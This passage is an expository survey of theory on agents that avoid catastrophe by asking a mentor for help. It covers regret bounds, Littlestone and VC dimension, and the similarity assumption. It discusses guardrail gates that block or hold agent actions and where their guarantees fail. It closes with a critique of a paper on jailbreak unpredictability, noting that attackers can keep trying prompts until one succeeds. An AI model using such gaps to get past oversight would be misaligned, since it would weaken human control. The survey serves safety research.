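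Guardrails for current AI agents also use the idea of stopping when unsure, but without the proof. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned model to predict what an agent's actions will lead to. It lets each action pass, blocks it, or holds it if the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps. A hold triggers a cautious intervention, much as the imitator turns to its mentor. But the confidence comes from a trained model, so there is no guarantee that a correct hypothesis contributed to the decision.

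*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a guarantee for such gates without a prior, by setting the blocking threshold from a finite sample of past cases. The gate may have to block everything to meet this guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next, whereas the 2024 harm bound allows the agent to react.

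## Can a learner avoid catastrophe without a prior over hypotheses?

A Bayesian learner that asks for help avoids catastrophe by never discarding the true hypothesis, so its designer has to know roughly how much prior weight that hypothesis has. Plaut and colleagues don't need this number. They assume instead that a mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent still makes mistakes, but it acts alone only where this assumption implies that a mistake can do little harm.

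### Surviving every round

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers. It either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds. It never observes a payoff, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

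The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.96, the regret is 0.03. Low regret doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues think that any high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if they can't find one.

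Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. An agent with an extra risk of $1/\sqrt T$ in each round meets that standard. Over a million rounds, its extra risk is 0.1 per cent per round, and its chance of surviving them all is below $10^{-434}$. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to shrink to zero. To keep the total extra risk to 1 per cent over a million rounds, the average per round can be at most about one in 100 million.

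### Why occasional questions can fail

Without further assumptions about the mentor, no agent can meet this standard unless it keeps asking questions at a steady rate. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly fails to survive where the mentor certainly would.

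The proof uses many small risks. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections, and it gets about 4,500 of them wrong. Each section comes up about 100 times, and each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is roughly one in 77,000. This example satisfies the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions, in the sense that a wrong action near a known case carries little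 risk. That assumption therefore isn't enough by itself, and the mentor's rule also has to be simple enough to learn.

### Littlestone dimension and VC dimension

Two numbers measure how hard a set of rules is to learn. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer after each guess. Suppose a doctor's limit is one, two, three or four tablets, and the learner doesn't know which. The adversary asks whether three tablets are allowed and declares the learner's guess wrong. Either answer leaves two possible limits, so the adversary can ask about a number of tablets that only one of them allows and declare that guess wrong too. Only one limit is then left and the learner makes no more mistakes, so the dimension is 2.

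To force $d$ mistakes, the adversary needs a tree of questions with $2^d$ different series of answers, and a different rule has to fit each series. The dimension of a set of $N$ rules is therefore at most $\log_2 N$, the same limit as in the halving argument. It can be much lower, and is only 1 for Littlestone's million rules that each answer "yes" to a different case. The dimension is infinite if the doctor's maximum can be any point on a continuous scale, because the adversary can keep halving the range forever.

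The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign every combination of verdicts. Suppose the doctor approves doses between some minimum and some maximum. Rules of this kind can produce all four combinations of verdicts on any two doses, but none can approve the lowest and highest of three doses while refusing the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and it can be finite when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as with a single cut-off on a continuous scale.

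Plaut and colleagues' main guarantee holds if the mentor's rule comes from a known set with a finite Littlestone dimension, even if an adversary picks the situations. If the situations are random enough that none comes up far more often than the rest, a finite VC dimension is enough. Both dimensions are infinite for the set of all programs, so the designer has to choose a narrower set. The method therefore still assumes realizability, meaning that the chosen set contains the mentor's rule.

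### Acting only near earlier advice

The similarity assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, limits how much the agent loses by borrowing advice. If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ is used in situation $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in $x$ by at most

$$L \times \text{distance}(x, x'),$$

for some constant $L$ that the agent doesn't need to know. The agent then works as follows.

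1. It replaces the set of rules with a finite list that still contains a good match for the mentor, and gives every rule on the list the same weight.
2. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each rule that predicted a different action.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. That rule proposes an action.
4. It looks for the most similar earlier situation on record in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.

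Step 2 limits the number of mistakes and step 4 limits the regret from each one, so the total regret is at most the product of the two limits. The equal weights in step 1 are in effect a prior, but the limit on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The Bayesian imitator's limit on questions grows with a power of $1/w$, because it must hold even when a single mistake is fatal.

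The doctor's cut-off on a continuous scale shows why it matters so much whether mistakes do little harm. An adversary can force any number of mistakes by choosing doses ever closer to the cut-off. Plaut and colleagues give a separate method for problems like this, with one feature and few changes of verdict. It divides the range into short intervals, requests feedback once in each interval where a case appears, and reuses the answer there. After an interval has seen a set number of cases, the method splits it in half and requests feedback again in each half. All the mistakes fall in intervals that contain the cut-off, and each split halves the harm a mistake there can do.

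Suppose there are a million patients, doses range from 0 to 1, and $L = 1$. If the method starts with 20,000 intervals, it asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, whatever doses the adversary picks. A learner that is never allowed to make a mistake could have to ask about all million patients.

### How risk and questions depend on the horizon

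For situations with $n$ features and a set of rules with Littlestone dimension $d$, the main algorithm has an expected regret and an expected number of questions of order

$$dL\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\,\bigl(d\log T + D^n\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two situations. As $T$ grows, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds with a question go to zero.

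An agent faces less total risk over a longer run because it knows $T$ in advance and uses a stricter standard of similarity when $T$ is larger. With one feature, an agent planning for a million rounds acts alone only within a distance of 1/10,000 of earlier advice, while an agent planning for a trillion rounds does so only within 1/100,000,000. Within any single run, the risk still builds up from round to round.

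*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by the same three researchers and Juan Liévano-Karim, improves on these figures. It shows how to turn any learner that does well with feedback in every round into one that asks in only $k$ of the $T$ rounds on average, chosen at random, but makes up to $T/k$ times as many mistakes in expectation. A learner that would make 20 mistakes with full feedback makes at most 200 in expectation if it asks in one round in ten. The test for similar situations is then added, as before.

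The table shows the limits calculated from the two papers' proofs for the easiest case, with one feature between 0 and 1, two actions, $d = 1$ and $L = 1$.

| Rounds | Method | Rounds with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Plaut and colleagues | about 12% | at most 30% |
| 1 million | *Safe Learning* | about 3.4% | at most 3.2% |
| 1 trillion | Plaut and colleagues | about 1% | at most 0.6% |
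| 1 trillion | *Safe Learning* | about 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

Both methods need far more questions as the number of features grows, because the agent needs advice near every situation it might meet. In *Safe Learning*, the share of rounds with a question is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, the share falls to a tenth after 10,000 rounds with one feature, and after $10^{22}$ rounds with ten. *Safe Learning* acknowledges that when $n$ is large, its bounds are barely better than asking every time, and suggests that a set of recorded examples could save the agent from covering the whole space with questions.

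Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to update a weight for each rule in the finite list from step 1. If $d = 1{,}000$, the largest value possible for a list of $2^{1000}$ rules, and there are a million rounds, the finite list can contain about $10^{3434}$ rules.

### When actions change what comes next

Plaut and colleagues' first model compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations. This comparison misses harm of the kind in "Heaven or Hell", because once the agent is in the worse world, every later action is as good as that world allows. *Safe Learning* compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place but whose later situations result from the mentor's own actions.

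The algorithm stays the same. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies the similarity assumption. One can therefore define catastrophe as ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't. If borrowed advice also leads to nearly the same next situations as the mentor's own action, the agent reaches nearly the same situations as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities. Its regret in reward is then at most about $T$ times its limit on catastrophe. In the table's easiest case, that is about 32,000 points over a million rounds in which the mentor could earn up to a million.

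Kosoy's 2019 Bayesian method has a comparable guarantee, but it assumes a finite number of situations, and its regret grows in proportion to that number. *Safe Learning* allows infinitely many, which suits a world where no situation occurs twice.

Sarah Liaw and Plaut's 2026 conference paper, *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no agent can safely find out whether acting is worthwhile, so it must always abstain to stay safe. Their own agent explores only within a trusted region around familiar situations. It has low average regret when situations are drawn at random from a fixed source, but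 its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes back to a universal prior. Its agent treats novelty as bad in itself and maximises expected value almost all the time, while mentors step in less and less often.

### Do similar situations have similar moral stakes?

Plaut and colleagues prove that without the similarity assumption, no agent whose questions become rare can avoid catastrophe, even when situations are random and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. A single mistake could then be fatal, so the agent would have to make none.

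*Safe Learning* defends the assumption with an example about X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, the paper argues, the two spots wouldn't really be similar, and a better description would put them far apart. The agent only needs a way to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest earlier one, not the better description itself.

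This defence makes the assumption true by choosing the right measure of distance, which requires somebody to know that measure. Moral judgements often depend on a single fact. Two operations can differ only in whether the patient consented, and two commands to delete a file can differ only in whether the file is the last copy. The hospital's first patient with the rare disorder may resemble the previous thousand except in one line of the medical record. If the measure gives that line no special importance, the agent finds many similar patients for whom the doctor approved the dose, and it gives the dose without asking.

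In theory, a large $L$ can accommodate such cases. If a safe situation and a fatal one can be as close as 0.001, $L$ has to be at least 1,000. In the table's easiest case, the *Safe Learning* bound on added risk then takes $10^{20}$ rounds to fall to 1 per cent, compared with $10^8$ for $L = 1$. The agent also can't tell when the assumption fails, because it never observes payoffs.

A designer could be cautious and treat every difference as important. With 100 yes-or-no features, the agent would then have to ask about every new combination, and there are about $10^{30}$ of them. If the designer knows that only ten particular features matter, the agent has to ask about at most 1,024 combinations. Specifying which ten of the 100 matter takes about 44 bits, and those bits eliminate nearly all of the questions. They are information about what people value, which a Bayesian designer would have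 put in the prior.

The similarity assumption solves the problem of rival hypotheses that match the mentor except in a single case, which can keep the Bayesian imitator asking in every round. Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores a supposed exception if the mentor has already given advice in a very similar case. This is sensible for most possible exceptions, because nobody would make them, but dangerous for the few that people do make. Both the agent and the imitator need some way to tell which exceptions people make before the first such case arises.

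Designers will probably have to get the similarity measure from a trained network, which may have learned from its training text that consent matters. However, the proofs assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, and *Safe Learning* notes that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

### Can anyone predict the number of mistakes?

All of these guarantees depend on the Littlestone dimension $d$, which is hard to compute. In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can estimate $d$ to within an arbitrarily small percentage error, even when given a table of every rule's answer to every case. In 2023 Manurangsi extended this result to estimates within any constant factor, under stronger assumptions.

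Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply these results to language models. They treat each safe response to a forbidden request as a rule that outputs "yes" for the tokens it contains. A model's reply is then an attempt to learn that rule token by token. They argue that nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make, because nobody can efficiently estimate the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. They see this as an advantage, since attackers face the same difficulty as honest users. Their argument applies to people who don't know the safe responses and can only prompt the model and look up which tokens belong to which responses.

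They illustrate it with a few prompts. GPT-4o's answer to a question about the 2017 paper was acceptable, but they could not have predicted it. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o and three other models began their answers with the expected sentence. A prompt with a false hint produced a wrong answer.

The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, because the hardness results concern the worst tables and Spelda and Stritecky don't show that a real model's safe responses form one. Even for the worst table, $\log_2 N$ is an upper limit that anyone can compute, so a designer with a list of a million rules knows that the best learner makes at most 20 mistakes. The designer just can't efficiently find out how far below 20 the true value is.

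The Littlestone dimension also describes how many mistakes the best learner makes on the worst series of cases, when it is corrected after each one. A language model gets no such corrections while it writes. Developers can estimate how often it gives unsafe answers by testing it on a sample of requests. In their demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky take the mistake bound to be 13 because the preferred sentence has 13 tokens. But a set of rules needs at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, members to have a Littlestone dimension of 13, and a set containing only one response has a dimension of zero.

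Attackers don't need the dimension either. They can try prompts until one works, as the false hint did. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible and claim only that an attacker who doesn't know the safe response will find it hard to steer a model towards the exact opposite of that response.
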